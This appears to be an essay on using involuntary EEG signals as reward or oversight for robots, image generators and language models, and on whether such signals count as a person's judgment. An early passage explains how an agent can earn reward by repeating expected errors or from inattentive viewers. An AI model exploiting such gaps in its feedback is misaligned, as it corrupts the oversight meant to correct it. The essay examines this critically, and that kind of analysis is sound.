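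A learning robot could lose reward for good movements that surprise its viewers. Suppose an arm finds a safer but unexpected route behind a bottle, and the movement startles the people watching. If the decoder reports an error on 75% of these movements and on 25% of familiar ones, then at α = 0.3 and one point per report, the agent loses an average of 0.15 more points for each unusual movement than for a familiar one. The agent will give up the better route unless the task reward makes up the difference.

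If the arm has knocked the lid off a jar on each of its last twenty attempts, viewers expect the mistake, so their response may shrink and p may fall. With f = 0.5 − p, a low p adds to the agent's reward for knocking the lid off again.

Repetition alone may not make an error expected, though. In the brain-scanning experiment *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, half of a partner's actions were errors, and people's brains still responded to them. A cue before each action told people what to expect, and the high error rate did not override that expectation. A viewer who knows what the robot is supposed to do may therefore keep responding to its failures for quite a while.

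Surprise is still useful feedback. People usually expect a robot to do its job, so a surprising movement is often a bad one. People standing next to a heavy robot arm also have good reason to want it to move predictably. In one study that Achanccaray and colleagues review, participants preferred the more predictable control strategy, which also produced weaker error responses.

People can disapprove of an action that is neither a surprise nor a slip. A viewer sees a slip when a robot drops a can. But if the robot neatly throws away a letter that the viewer wanted to keep, the viewer has nothing to respond to until they learn which letter it was, and the recorded epoch has ended by then.

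In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) deliberately used surprise as a training signal. They recorded the brain activity of 20 people driving in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. They then trained a neural network to predict, from the scene alone, whether the braking would produce a strong brain response. When they used that prediction as a penalty in training a self-driving agent, the agent became better at avoiding collisions. Once the network has been trained, it can supply the penalty without a person's involvement.

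The penalty works as a warning about dangerous scenes, but nobody in the experiment judged the agent's driving. The drivers were responding to another car while they drove. The penalty also depends only on the scene, so at that moment an agent that brakes perfectly receives the same penalty as one about to crash.

### Brain signals as preference data

Researchers can train a decoder to detect preferences by using people's own ratings as labels. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten people text prompts and the images a model had made from them. The viewers pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The decoder received two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the press, and it matched the rating 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

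The researchers then used the decoder to decide when an image needed another attempt. If it estimated less than a 50% chance that the viewer was satisfied, a language model rewrote the prompt and the image model tried again, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people rated as satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. But this compares the final images only with the first attempts, and several rounds of rewriting might improve an image without any brain signal. A fairer test would have included a second group that used a button instead of the decoder, or a loop that stopped at random.

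*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using brain signals to train language models themselves. Its training objective includes the sum

r(x, y) + αB(x, y)

In the formula, x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the score from a reward model trained on ordinary ratings, and B is a signal from brain regions that assign value to things. A second model could predict B for answers that nobody has read while wearing a sensor. The formula is a theoretical proposal that no experiment has tested.

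*Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) describes an experiment that used brain responses, without any ratings, to infer which face a person had in mind. Each of the 29 participants silently counted how often their target face appeared in a stream of two faces a second. The algorithm starts with a guess at the target face and measures how much each face in the stream differs from that guess. It then tests how well the EEG predicts those differences, compared with shuffled EEG. The closer the guess is to the target, the better the prediction should be.

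On average, the true face ranked between sixth and seventh among 60 candidates, compared with about thirtieth by chance. When the algorithm searched for a face instead of ranking candidates, the result was typically so close to the target that people in a validation study could not have told the two apart.

Grizou and colleagues analysed the data afterwards rather than live, and pooled 9,234 responses from all 29 people. To test single targets, they also replaced the faces people had seen with newly generated ones at the same distances from a target. The researchers had assigned the target faces, so the algorithm recovered what people were told to look for, not necessarily what they liked.

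### What involuntary feedback saves, and what it costs

The practical case for these signals is strong for some people. Kim and colleagues argue that button presses and preference labels are tiring. According to *Evaluating robotic actions*, surgical robots need feedback from doctors who have little time to label movements. Zhang and colleagues consider people who cannot easily speak or type, such as patients with the motor neuron disease ALS. For them, an imperfect brain signal may be much better than having no say.

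Designers also hope that involuntary feedback is more honest. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* argues that some of the brain's valuation processes need no intention, which gives the data "a degree of objectivity". An annotator can click at random to finish sooner, or rate everything highly to be polite, but an error-related potential is presumably harder to produce on demand.

However, viewers can easily fail to produce an error signal. Achanccaray and colleagues describe studies in which boredom and heavy mental workload weakened the response. If a viewer stops paying attention, the decoder will tend to give a low p, which the agent receives as approval under f = 0.5 − p. This makes the lapse harder for researchers to see than a skipped question.

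The larger drawback is that the viewer can't reconsider. A person rating a robot's movement can watch it again, notice that the strange detour avoided a cable, and change the rating. When the reward is based on an error-related potential, the viewer's first response has already gone into it, possibly before the viewer was aware of noticing anything.

Zhang and colleagues had people rate each image twice and excluded every trial in which the two ratings differed, because ambiguous cases produce less distinct brain signals. This is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but the 81% accuracy therefore applies only to images that people rated the same way both times. The decoder's accuracy is unknown for images on which people changed their minds, where a second look matters most.

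Engineers could replay the flagged actions and let viewers withdraw their feedback, but this would take up some of the time that the brain signal saved. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* instead favours keeping explicit ratings and using the brain signal only as a supplement. But in its formula, the brain signal can still override the rating. Suppose people prefer answer A, and the reward model scores it 0.2 points above answer B, while the brain signal is one point higher for B. If the brain signal is weighted at α = 0.3, B comes out 0.1 points ahead, and the model learns to give B even though people prefer A.

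## Whether the signals come before awareness

Writers on brain-computer interfaces often claim that these systems read a response before the person is conscious of it. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, a legal study of brain-controlled weapons, describes a soldier watching a rapid stream of images from an armed vehicle. The soldier's brain reacts to a target within 250 to 500 milliseconds, the gun fires on that reaction, and the soldier becomes aware of the target only afterwards. Koecke supports the claim about awareness with engineering reviews and works of law and ethics rather than experiments on when people become aware of what they see.

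The claim that the signals come before awareness conflates four ideas. A signal can come before a button press, before the person has reached a decision, or before they are aware of what they have seen. It can also occur when the person never becomes aware of what they saw. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

It is easiest to show that a signal comes before a button press, but this is also the weakest evidence that it comes before awareness, because nearly any brain response to an image occurs before the hand moves. The recordings that Zhang and colleagues used to decode satisfaction ended just before the press, but by then the viewers had surely seen the picture and may well have decided whether they were satisfied.

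A decision is harder to time because it has no visible start. The P300 depends on the viewer sorting the images, so it can't come before the sorting begins. It comes before any decision about what to do with the bag only because the viewer hasn't been asked to make one.

Viewers in image search seem to become aware of the targets. They count them, and when they miss one during an attentional blink, the decoder usually misses it too.

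Image-search decoders such as Sajda and colleagues' use about a second of EEG. Even if the first part of that recording came before awareness, the software could not compute a score until the recording ended, and many people can notice a gun and press a button in about a second.

### The P300 and conscious perception

The P300 itself might still come before awareness, even if the machine's output doesn't. Researchers have argued for years about the late part of the P300, called the P3b. According to the global workspace account of consciousness, people become conscious of something when information about it becomes available across the brain for use in speech, memory and action. Supporters take the P3b as a sign that this has happened.

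People in these experiments usually have to report what they see, so a brain response that appears only when they see something might come from seeing it or from preparing to report it. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* (2018) describes experiments in which Pitts and colleagues tried to separate the two. People saw two types of stimulus and had to respond to only one. A strong P3b followed when they perceived the type that mattered for the task, but there was no P3b when they perceived the other type, although they later said they had seen it. An earlier brain response, the visual awareness negativity, still differed between seen and unseen stimuli.

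In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* (2014), Pitts and colleagues argue that people were conscious of the stimuli in both cases, because they could easily report them when asked. On this view, the P3b reflects further processing of information the person is already conscious of.

The weak point is that people filled in a questionnaire about the irrelevant stimuli only after a block of 600 trials. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* objects that they were probably generalising from memories of stimuli that hadn't mattered to them and had appeared, on average, more than five minutes earlier. They might have seen the irrelevant stimuli only dimly, which could also explain the missing P3b.

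Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested whether degraded perception explains why the P3b disappears when people have nothing to report. Their first experiment found that perception was degraded in that condition. In the second, however, degraded perception did not change the size of the P3b. It is therefore unlikely to be why the P3b disappears, and the evidence now favours the view that the P3b reflects later processing for the task.

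The dispute makes little difference to the case of Koecke's soldier, because neither side puts the P3b before awareness. On the global workspace account, it marks the arrival of awareness, and according to Pitts and colleagues, it comes afterwards. Koecke's claim could still be true of earlier brain activity, which a decoder can also use if it takes in the whole second after an image. But a single score doesn't show which part of that second produced it.

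Pitts and colleagues' result also implies that a screener who is looking for guns might clearly see a knife, and be able to describe it if asked, without producing a P3b. So a low score doesn't mean that the screener saw nothing of interest.

### Noticed and unnoticed errors

The case that the brain can respond without awareness is stronger for errors. After people make a mistake, their EEG usually shows an early negative wave, the error-related negativity, which peaks within about 100 milliseconds. A slower positive wave, the error positivity, follows roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake.

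In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) tested which of these depends on awareness by studying a mistake that people often fail to notice. They asked fifteen students to look away from a circle that flashed at the edge of a screen. A sudden flash attracts the eyes automatically, so people often glance at it before looking the other way. One second after the flash, a cross appeared where the students should have been looking, and they pressed the space bar if they thought their eyes had first gone the wrong way.

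The students looked towards the flash in 18.6% of the analysed trials, and failed to report about 60% of these errors. The early wave was about the same size whether or not they reported the error, while the late wave was much larger for reported errors. Students also slowed down after an error they reported, taking 349 milliseconds to start their next correct eye movement, compared with 321 milliseconds after an unreported one. They nearly always corrected the mistaken eye movement in both cases.

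People may notice an error without reporting it, which casts doubt on many researchers' conclusion that the brain detects errors the person never notices. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues acknowledged that the students might have been briefly aware of an error and lost track of it before they could respond. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (2020) adds that having to press a button to report an error may bias people towards not reporting it, so they may have half noticed some of the "unnoticed" errors.

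Shalgi and Deouell (2013) review a stricter test of their own in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* After each response, people said whether it had been right and then bet money on that judgment. When people made an error but bet heavily that they had been right, the early wave was no larger than after a correct response. When they reported an error and bet heavily that they had made one, the wave was significantly larger. Less confident judgments produced a wave of intermediate size.

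Shalgi and Deouell counted eleven studies, including some of their own, that had repeated the finding that the early wave is the same size for noticed and unnoticed errors, and six that had found a larger wave for noticed errors. The type of task doesn't explain the split. *Error awareness and the insula* (2013) notes that a later study also asked people to look away from a flash, but found that the early wave varied with awareness.

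The betting experiment is a good reason to doubt that the early wave occurs without any awareness, but it has a weakness. Someone who confidently misses an error may have misread the stimulus, in which case the brain had no mismatch to detect. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had already raised this objection to an earlier experiment on confidence. Their own task largely avoids this problem because the students' eyes corrected even the unreported errors, so some part of the brain must have had the right answer.

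People can also know about an error without producing the early wave. In Dumsky, Maier and colleagues' *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (2025), people pressed one of three keys to identify the middle letter in a row. The letters on either side always belonged to a different key. In a third of the trials, a meaningless shape replaced the middle letter, so people had to guess. But they knew the key for the outer letters was always wrong, so if they pressed it by accident, they could recognise the error without knowing the right answer.

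Of 33 people, 21 were good at this and recognised 82% of such errors. Their EEG showed the late wave but no early one. There was a small early difference when errors were compared with correct responses to letters that stayed visible for longer, which Dumsky and colleagues attribute to the effect of the masks on correct trials. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (2015) similarly reports that people with lesions in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain, had impaired early error monitoring but could still signal their errors.

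Like Dumsky and colleagues' participants, someone supervising a robot often knows that a movement is wrong but not what the right one would be. If the same pattern holds for a machine's errors, a decoder that relied on the early wave would miss some of the errors that the supervisor consciously noticed.

These experiments don't show that the brain registers a robot's mistake before the viewer is aware of it, because they all recorded responses to people's own mistakes. The brain registers a person's own slip within a tenth of a second. One explanation for this very early wave is that the brain compares the right movement with a copy of the command it has just sent to the muscles. It sends no command for a robot's movement, so the viewer has to see the movement first.

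### Steering a cursor without knowing it

*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known demonstration of control without awareness. People wearing EEG caps watched a cursor jump from point to point on a grid, where a red marker in one corner showed the target. Their brain responses to the jumps influenced the cursor, but they did not know that this was possible.

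The cursor first made 600 random jumps while the researchers recorded EEG responses from 19 people. For each person, they trained a decoder to distinguish responses to jumps straight towards the target from responses to jumps at least 135 degrees off course. The decoder used the EEG from 50 to 450 milliseconds after each jump. One peak, at about 180 milliseconds, varied with how far off course the cursor had gone.

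Sixteen of the 19 people then continued with the decoder running live. If the decoder classified a jump as correct, the software made the cursor more likely to go in that direction again, and if it classified the jump as incorrect, the software made that direction less likely. The table shows the median number of jumps to reach the target.

| Grid | Random movement | Brain responses | Perfect feedback (simulated) |
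|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

On the smaller grid, brain responses therefore removed 14 of the 17 extra jumps that random movement takes, or 82%. On the larger grid, which the decoder was not trained on, they removed 88%. Some runs were long, which the medians don't show. The sixteen people watched 1,920 jumps on the smaller grid, and the cursor reached the target 88 times, or about once every 22 jumps.

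This is strong evidence that people can steer a machine without knowing it, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without being aware of their own judgments, because Zander and colleagues told them to judge every jump. After each one, people pressed one key for "acceptable" or another for "not acceptable". The computer logged the key presses but did not use them to move the cursor. People knew they were judging the jumps but didn't know what was guiding the cursor.

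The experiment also can't show whether the signal would be as useful if people weren't judging the jumps on purpose. Zander and colleagues call the responses automatic, and the peak at 180 milliseconds is early enough that part of the response may well come before awareness. But someone idly watching a cursor might have no view on whether it is heading for the target, and might not produce the same response.

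Engineers sometimes see it as an advantage that users don't know what information the machine is getting. Passive interfaces do not depend on that knowledge, according to *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* (2017). Zander and colleagues themselves warn that users' lack of awareness could endanger informed consent. Timing alone can't settle the separate question of whether a response that someone was unaware of can still be their own judgment.

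The cursor paused for about three seconds between jumps, which gave people plenty of time to become aware of a jump and change their minds about it. But they couldn't withdraw a response they didn't know they had given.

### How late a person can cancel

The ability to withdraw is central to an older debate about free will. A slow change in voltage over the brain's motor areas, called the readiness potential, usually comes before a voluntary movement. The physiologist Benjamin Libet found that it began before people said they had decided to move, so the conscious decision seemed not to cause the movement. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021), Libet thought the conscious mind could still veto the movement after the readiness potential had begun. For example, a person might feel an unconscious urge to hit someone and then hold back.

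In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can stop a movement. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment as a game against a brain-computer interface. After a green light came on, people waited about two seconds and then pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red stop light appeared. In the first phase, the stop light came on at random times. The researchers used the EEG from that phase to train a decoder to recognise readiness potentials. In the next phase, the decoder turned on the stop light when it predicted a movement.

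People could often cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, but not if the stop light came on less than about 200 milliseconds before the foot started to move. The researchers call this limit the point of no return.

Other methods put the limit elsewhere, so there is no single deadline that an engineer could build into every machine. *Probing for Intentions* (2019) reports an estimate of about 130 milliseconds, from an experiment that interrupted people with a probe as they prepared to move. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) reports that people could stop even after their muscles had become active, as long as the change in force on a sensor had not passed a threshold.

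These experiments also test very simple choices, such as when to press a button with a foot. The timing doesn't matter to anyone, and *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites evidence that deliberate choices may not produce the readiness potential that Libet found. The stop signal was a light, whereas a person who changes their mind has to notice a reason to stop without help, which could take much longer.

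Suppose a machine detects a readiness potential 500 milliseconds before a person's foot would move. If people can cancel a movement until 200 milliseconds before it starts, this person still has 300 milliseconds to do so. If the machine acts immediately, it may carry out an action that the person was about to abandon. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (2016), a review by the group behind the experiment, concludes that engineers should not trigger critical actions this way, because acting sooner takes away people's chance to reconsider. It adds that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial and may be impossible to identify in a single trial.

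Training people to suppress the brain signal probably wouldn't solve this. In *Suppress Me if You Can* (2021), people received feedback on the size of their readiness potential after every movement and tried to make it as small as possible. The researchers found no evidence that people could do this while still moving voluntarily. People who can cancel a movement may therefore still be unable to suppress the signal that the machine reads.

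### A machine that waits

None of these experiments measured how long people have to cancel a response to a picture. A P300 can occur without movement, so a viewer can't cancel it by keeping still. If a machine treats the P300 as a command, the point of no return is the moment when the machine takes an action that nobody can undo, and its designers choose when that happens.

Koecke's soldier can't veto a shot because the gun fires as soon as the decoder detects a response. If the gun waited two seconds, showed the soldier the target and accepted a command to hold fire, the soldier could veto the shot, even if the response had come before awareness. Any legal argument that starts from the missing veto therefore depends on the gun being designed to fire immediately.

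A delay gives people a veto only if they know what the machine is about to do. Zander and colleagues' participants had three seconds between jumps and still had no veto, because they didn't know there was anything to cancel. A viewer in an image search would need to know which picture the machine was about to act on. At three images a second, three more pictures would go by during a one-second delay, so the system would have to stop the stream and show the flagged picture again. In the earlier example of an hour's viewing with 2,106 flags, stopping for one second at each flag would add 35 minutes.

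For a single urgent action, a delay that gives the person time to stop the machine could cancel the whole gain in speed. Suppose the decoder needs half a second of EEG and the person then needs one second to look at the target and decide whether to stop the machine, so the machine acts after 1.5 seconds. If the same person could have recognised the target and pressed a button in 0.8 seconds, the button would have been faster and would have recorded a deliberate choice.

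A brain signal can save time without using up the time for a veto if the machine's first step is reversible. A robot arm that takes two seconds to reach a bottle can start moving on a brain signal, and the person can stop it before it touches anything. A gate can divert a bag to a side belt, and a screener can send it back. Turning a gun towards a target is also reversible, but firing it is not.

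Even with a well-designed delay, the machine acts unless the supervisor objects, so it cannot distinguish a supervisor who has looked away for two seconds from one who has checked the target and agrees. Requiring confirmation would remove that ambiguity, but the machine would then have to wait for a button press again.

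## What makes a response a person's own judgment

A button press doesn't guarantee a judgment either. A reviewer who has just dismissed ten harmless bags can press "clear" on the eleventh without really looking at it. So the lack of a button press isn't a good enough reason to say that a brain-derived signal falls short of human judgment.

"The person's response" can mean several things. Suppose an airport screener, told to look for guns, sees an X-ray of a suitcase containing an L-shaped object. Detection happens when her visual system picks out the L-shape from the clothes around it. Her reaction is whatever change the sight produces in her, such as a P300, a second glance or a faster heartbeat. She also has a preference about what happens next. Her shift ends in five minutes, so she would rather not open the bag. A judgment is a conclusion about the question at hand, based on what the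 person takes to be reasons. The screener notices a coil and a cord, concludes that the object is a hair dryer, and decides that the bag can go. A person endorses a response when they accept it as their own answer and would stand by it on reflection.

The screener may react to the hair dryer exactly as she would to a gun and still judge it harmless. She may judge that she has to open a bag but prefer not to. In a hurry, she may reach a judgment she wouldn't endorse an hour later. She can also endorse an answer she didn't produce, as when software flags a second bag and she looks at it and agrees.

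An EEG decoder receives only the reaction, from which it can estimate, with some error, whether she detected something that matched her instructions. If she noticed the coil and the cord after the recording ended, the decoder has no information about them.

### An argument with three premises

The case against counting a decoder's score as human oversight goes like this:

1. Oversight asks for a person's judgment of the case.
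2. A judgment answers to reasons, and the person can revise or withhold it.
3. An evoked brain response occurs whether or not the person would accept it.

So an evoked response is not what oversight asks for.

Even if every premise is true, a brain signal could still be evidence of a judgment. Zhang and colleagues' decoder usually guessed correctly whether viewers were satisfied with an image. But a friend who knows you well might guess your vote as accurately, and nobody would let the friend cast it for you. In image search, the viewer often hasn't formed a view on what should happen to any particular bag, so there is no judgment for the signal to reveal.

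### Whether reliable input from a human is enough

For some uses, oversight requires only reliable input from a human, not judgment. Engineers who train a robot on thousands of error responses don't need a considered verdict on each movement. The same is true of sorting satellite images that an analyst will then look at.

A brain response is harder to accept as a person's own judgment when it settles the case. A good airport sniffer dog is reliable too. When the dog sits down beside a suitcase, an officer treats this as a reason to search, but nobody thinks the dog has overseen the search. If the input has to be human as well as reliable, someone must explain what being human adds. The usual answers are that a person can understand the context, refuse, and explain the choice, all of which take judgment.

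In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly discusses a similar gap between reliably doing the right thing and doing it for the right reasons. She uses Immanuel Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Arpaly argues that even if the profit motive always led to fair prices, there would be something accidental about the grocer's fairness, because the grocer isn't responding to what makes fair prices right.

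A P300 can be reliable in the same accidental way. It depends partly on targets being rare, which has nothing to do with whether a bag is dangerous. The flags will mostly be right as long as guns are the only rare and striking things in the stream, but a snow globe might also get a high score because it is unusual.

An airport could still reasonably choose the signals if they found more guns than its screeners' considered verdicts did. People's judgment is often poor, and missing a gun is serious. But the airport would then be automating part of the decision and using a person's brain as a sensor. It would need to defend that choice on accuracy, without claiming that a person had judged each bag.

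### Judgment at a glance

Requiring a judgment to be responsive to reasons seems to exclude a lot of expert work. For example, a radiologist can see a tumour as soon as she opens a chest scan, without weighing any evidence, and she may find it hard to say how she recognised it.

People can make judgments without slow reasoning. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes beliefs and intentions as judgment-sensitive attitudes. Insofar as people are rational, they form such an attitude when they judge that they have compelling reason to, and drop it when they judge that there is compelling reason against it. Scanlon adds that these attitudes can arise without conscious judgment. What people take to be a reason also affects what they notice, what they overlook and what they do without thinking.

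Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, similarly holds that people can be answerable for an attitude even if they never consciously considered their reasons for it or have forgotten them. They are answerable if it makes sense to ask them to justify the attitude. It makes no sense to ask someone to justify their height or heartbeat, although a doctor could explain both.

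The radiologist meets this standard. Suppose she reads a letter in the file saying that a surgeon operated on that part of the lung last year. She now thinks the shadow may be scar tissue and orders another scan. She reached her first verdict in a fraction of a second, but she still revised it when she had a reason to.

People can withhold a judgment even if they can't believe the opposite at will. The radiologist couldn't simply have chosen not to see a tumour. It is enough that she would change her verdict if she saw a good reason to, and that she can avoid acting on it while she is unsure. In Scanlon's example, a person is deciding whether to jump from a moving car. Jumping would break bones, which counts so clearly against it that the person couldn't conclude otherwise, but the conclusion is still theirs because it depends on how they see the reasons.

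A judgment also doesn't have to come easily to be a person's own. In *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, Gertler challenges the view that beliefs are truly our own insofar as we form them directly on the basis of reasons. The argument centres on a thinker who struggles to bring a belief into line with the reasons. The radiologist might struggle in a similar way if the shadow still looks like a tumour after she has read the letter and she has to remind herself of the operation each time. Oversight needs the verdict she reaches after this effort, even though her first reaction keeps coming back.

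If she had been wearing an EEG cap, the decoder would have given the scan a high score before she read the letter. The letter would have changed her verdict but not the score. If she looked at the scan again, her P300 might well shrink, because it depends on how she sorts the images, so the response is sensitive to some reasons. But it can reflect only what she knew when the image appeared, and only as far as that affected whether the image looked like a target.

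### How responsive a mechanism has to be

In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) summarises a theory he developed with Mark Ravizza, in which responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees. People have "guidance control" of an action if the mechanism that leads to it, such as deliberation or habit, is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism must recognise reasons in a fairly orderly pattern, but it can fail to act on some of them.

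If we vary the screener's reasons, her P300 changes with one kind but not with most of the others that matter to her decision. If her supervisor tells her to look for knives, knives will produce a P300. If she learns that a gun belongs to a police officer with permission to carry it, she may decide to let the bag go, but the gun is still a target and will probably still produce a P300. If a colleague says that a bag's owner is about to miss a flight, she may open that bag first, but her P300 can't indicate which bag has priority.

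The result depends on what the mechanism includes. If it consists of the brain response, the decoder and a gate that opens at once, the news about the police officer can't change what happens to the bag. If the gate waits until the screener has looked again, the news can change the outcome, so the whole arrangement may be responsive enough even though the P300 is not.

Fischer's theory also requires people to make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it. Among other things, they must see that their choices have effects in the world, and have evidence for this view of themselves. A sailor who knows that the rudder is broken fails this condition. The people in Zander and colleagues' cursor experiment had the opposite problem, because their brain responses were steering the cursor and they didn't know it.

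### Huckleberry Finn's better instinct

Unlike the earlier cases, Arpaly's best-known example suggests that the considered verdict isn't always the better one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner and decides that he ought to turn Jim in, but then finds that he can't.

Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise if his reluctance comes from having gradually perceived that Jim is a person like himself. He would be acting for a moral reason without knowing it, and his instinct would be a better guide to moral reasons than his conscience. But if his reluctance came from a "purely atavistic mechanism", like people's fondness for animals with big eyes, he wouldn't be acting for reasons and would deserve no praise.

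If Arpaly is right, a person can respond to reasons that their considered view gets wrong. An experienced screener might feel uneasy about a bag and wrongly tell herself that it is fine. Her brain response could be like Huck's perception of Jim or like a fondness for big eyes, depending on what caused it, and the decoder's score doesn't reveal the cause.

Some philosophers dispute what the example proves. Sliwa (2016) argues in *Moral worth and moral knowledge* that an action has moral worth only if the person knows that it is right and acts out of concern for doing what is right. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck was so unaware of his reasons. When Twain read the episode to audiences in the 1890s, he had Huck add that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". On Holton's reading, Huck is confused and has no settled judgment for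 his instinct to overrule, and he already half recognises his loyalty to Jim as a moral reason.

Holton doesn't think responses people make without awareness are always accidents, though. To turn a bicycle left, a rider first steers briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Children learn to do this without realising it, but they do it reliably and when they need to. This is a good model for some expert responses. But the steering serves a turn the rider intends to make, and it stops if the rider changes their mind. Zander and colleagues' participants intended to rate the cursor's jumps, not to move the cursor.

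Even on Arpaly's reading, Huck's case gives little support for letting a machine act on a brain response alone. When the slave hunters ask Huck about the man on his raft, he tells them the man is white. He knows what he is saying, and his reluctance to turn Jim in can protect Jim only because he says it.

A system would also have to tell good instincts from bad ones. Arpaly mentions people with liberal views who cross the road when they see someone of another race. Their instincts are worse than their opinions. If the system always chose the fast response, it would follow Huck's instinct, but it would also follow theirs.

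### The flag a screener would disown

Suppose a decoder flags the bag with the hair dryer and a gate diverts it, but the screener protests that she never thought the bag held a gun. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom Scanlon quotes, says that every event in a person's mind is theirs in a trivial sense, but that we shouldn't identify people with mental events towards which they are merely passive.

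Frankfurt's account of free will strongly supports her protest. People have first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug. They can also want a particular desire to move them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants to act on a different desire. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that such an addict can describe the craving as "a force other than his own". The screener could describe the flag in much the same way, because she wants her verdict to move the gate, but her first reaction moved it instead.

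*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) objects to this kind of account on the grounds that people can't always disown what they would like to disown. It gives the example of an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to drink to have no effect, though the desire may still be a central part of who she is. Smith similarly holds that a person who fears spiders while sincerely denying that they are dangerous is answerable for both attitudes. A person with egalitarian beliefs may likewise treat someone's race as a reason not to hire them, and stating the beliefs doesn't settle what the person takes to be a reason.

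So whether the reaction was the screener's own depends on what produced the flag, and her protest doesn't settle it. If a loose electrode produced the flag, it reflects nothing about her. If a slammed door startled her while the bag was on the screen, the reaction was hers but had nothing to do with the bag. Scanlon imagines a neuroscientist who makes someone feel a moment of hatred by stimulating their brain. We learn nothing interesting about that person from the feeling, because anyone would react the same way. But if the screener reacts more strongly, week after week, to bags containing a certain religious item, on Scanlon's and Smith's views the reaction may reflect on her even though she rejects it.

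This does not seem to be a reason for the gate to act on the reaction. Scanlon compares two settings where spontaneous reactions matter differently. A wife might reasonably wish that her husband thought of her feelings without having to remind himself. Between strangers, we mainly expect people to check their first responses before they act. Oversight of a baggage scanner is much closer to dealings between strangers, and a biased reaction is a reason for the screener to look again.

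These philosophers disagree about when a reaction belongs to a person. But whichever of them is right, the flag wasn't the screener's judgment of this bag, because she judged that it held a hair dryer.

### Policies adopted in advance

A person can accept a brain response before it occurs. Suppose an analyst who searches satellite images tries the headset, studies its error rates and decides that, during this search, the software should treat any response of hers that crosses the threshold as her flag. In the earlier example of an hour's viewing, most of the flags were false. The analyst would disown each false flag on a second look but could still think her policy was a good one, because it saves so much time.

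Bratman (2017) argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that to govern themselves, people need a reasonably coherent standpoint that guides what they think and do. Their plans and general policies are an important part of that standpoint, including policies about how much weight to give a consideration. The analyst's policy could therefore make the flags hers in a sense that they would not be if she had never thought about the headset.

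But Bratman also distinguishes self-government from self-management. In Greek legend, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without steering towards them. He manages his future conduct, but he isn't governing himself while the ropes hold him. An analyst who can't stop a flag from taking effect is in a similar position, even if she chose the arrangement that morning for good reasons.

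A policy that works through a headset also differs from an ordinary plan. Someone may decide in the morning how to answer an interviewer's questions that evening. The person still has to intend the answer when the question comes, and can notice that it no longer fits. As Bratman points out, the morning's intention doesn't reach a "ghostly hand" over time and move the person's mouth. With the headset, only a brain response has to occur between the morning's policy and the evening's flag.

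A standing order at a bank is a closer comparison. A tenant who sets one up for the rent pays it each month, even while asleep, and can't complain that the bank acted without permission. But the tenant hasn't considered whether to pay this month's rent. In the same way, the analyst has authorised the whole class of flags without judging any one of them.

That may be enough if a flag only puts an image on her review list, because the policy already settles how she wants to choose images for a second look. But if a flag fires a missile, someone has to decide whether to destroy this vehicle on this road now, and no one setting a policy that morning could have known who would be standing next to it.

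Accepting a device may not be enough to give a person control over what it does. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, argues against Fischer and Ravizza that people can take responsibility for a reasons-responsive mechanism without guiding the action it produces. (Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment.) The analyst can still take on duties for the future. *Responsibility beyond Control* distinguishes being responsible for something in the future from taking responsibility for it. The analyst could take responsibility by promising to monitor the error rate and to take off the headset when it rises.

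Suppose a second analyst wears the same headset because her employer ordered her to. The decoder, the images and the accuracy are the same, but she didn't choose the policy and can't suspend it.

Being under orders matters much more for a brain signal than for a spoken answer. Orders don't normally deprive people of their judgment. If a hospital orders a radiologist to read a scan, the diagnosis is still hers, because the order leaves the answer to her. But an order to wear the headset leaves the second analyst very little to decide. Once the stream starts, she can choose whether to keep attending to the images, but not what to flag. With an evoked response, a person exercises judgment mainly by choosing the policy, and the second analyst's employer has made that choice for her.

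The second analyst might agree with the order and approve of the flags, but they would have gone out without her approval. She would then resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad to have the craving but would have acted on it anyway. Scanlon notes that this addict is morally responsible for taking the drug but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on.

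### Approval afterwards

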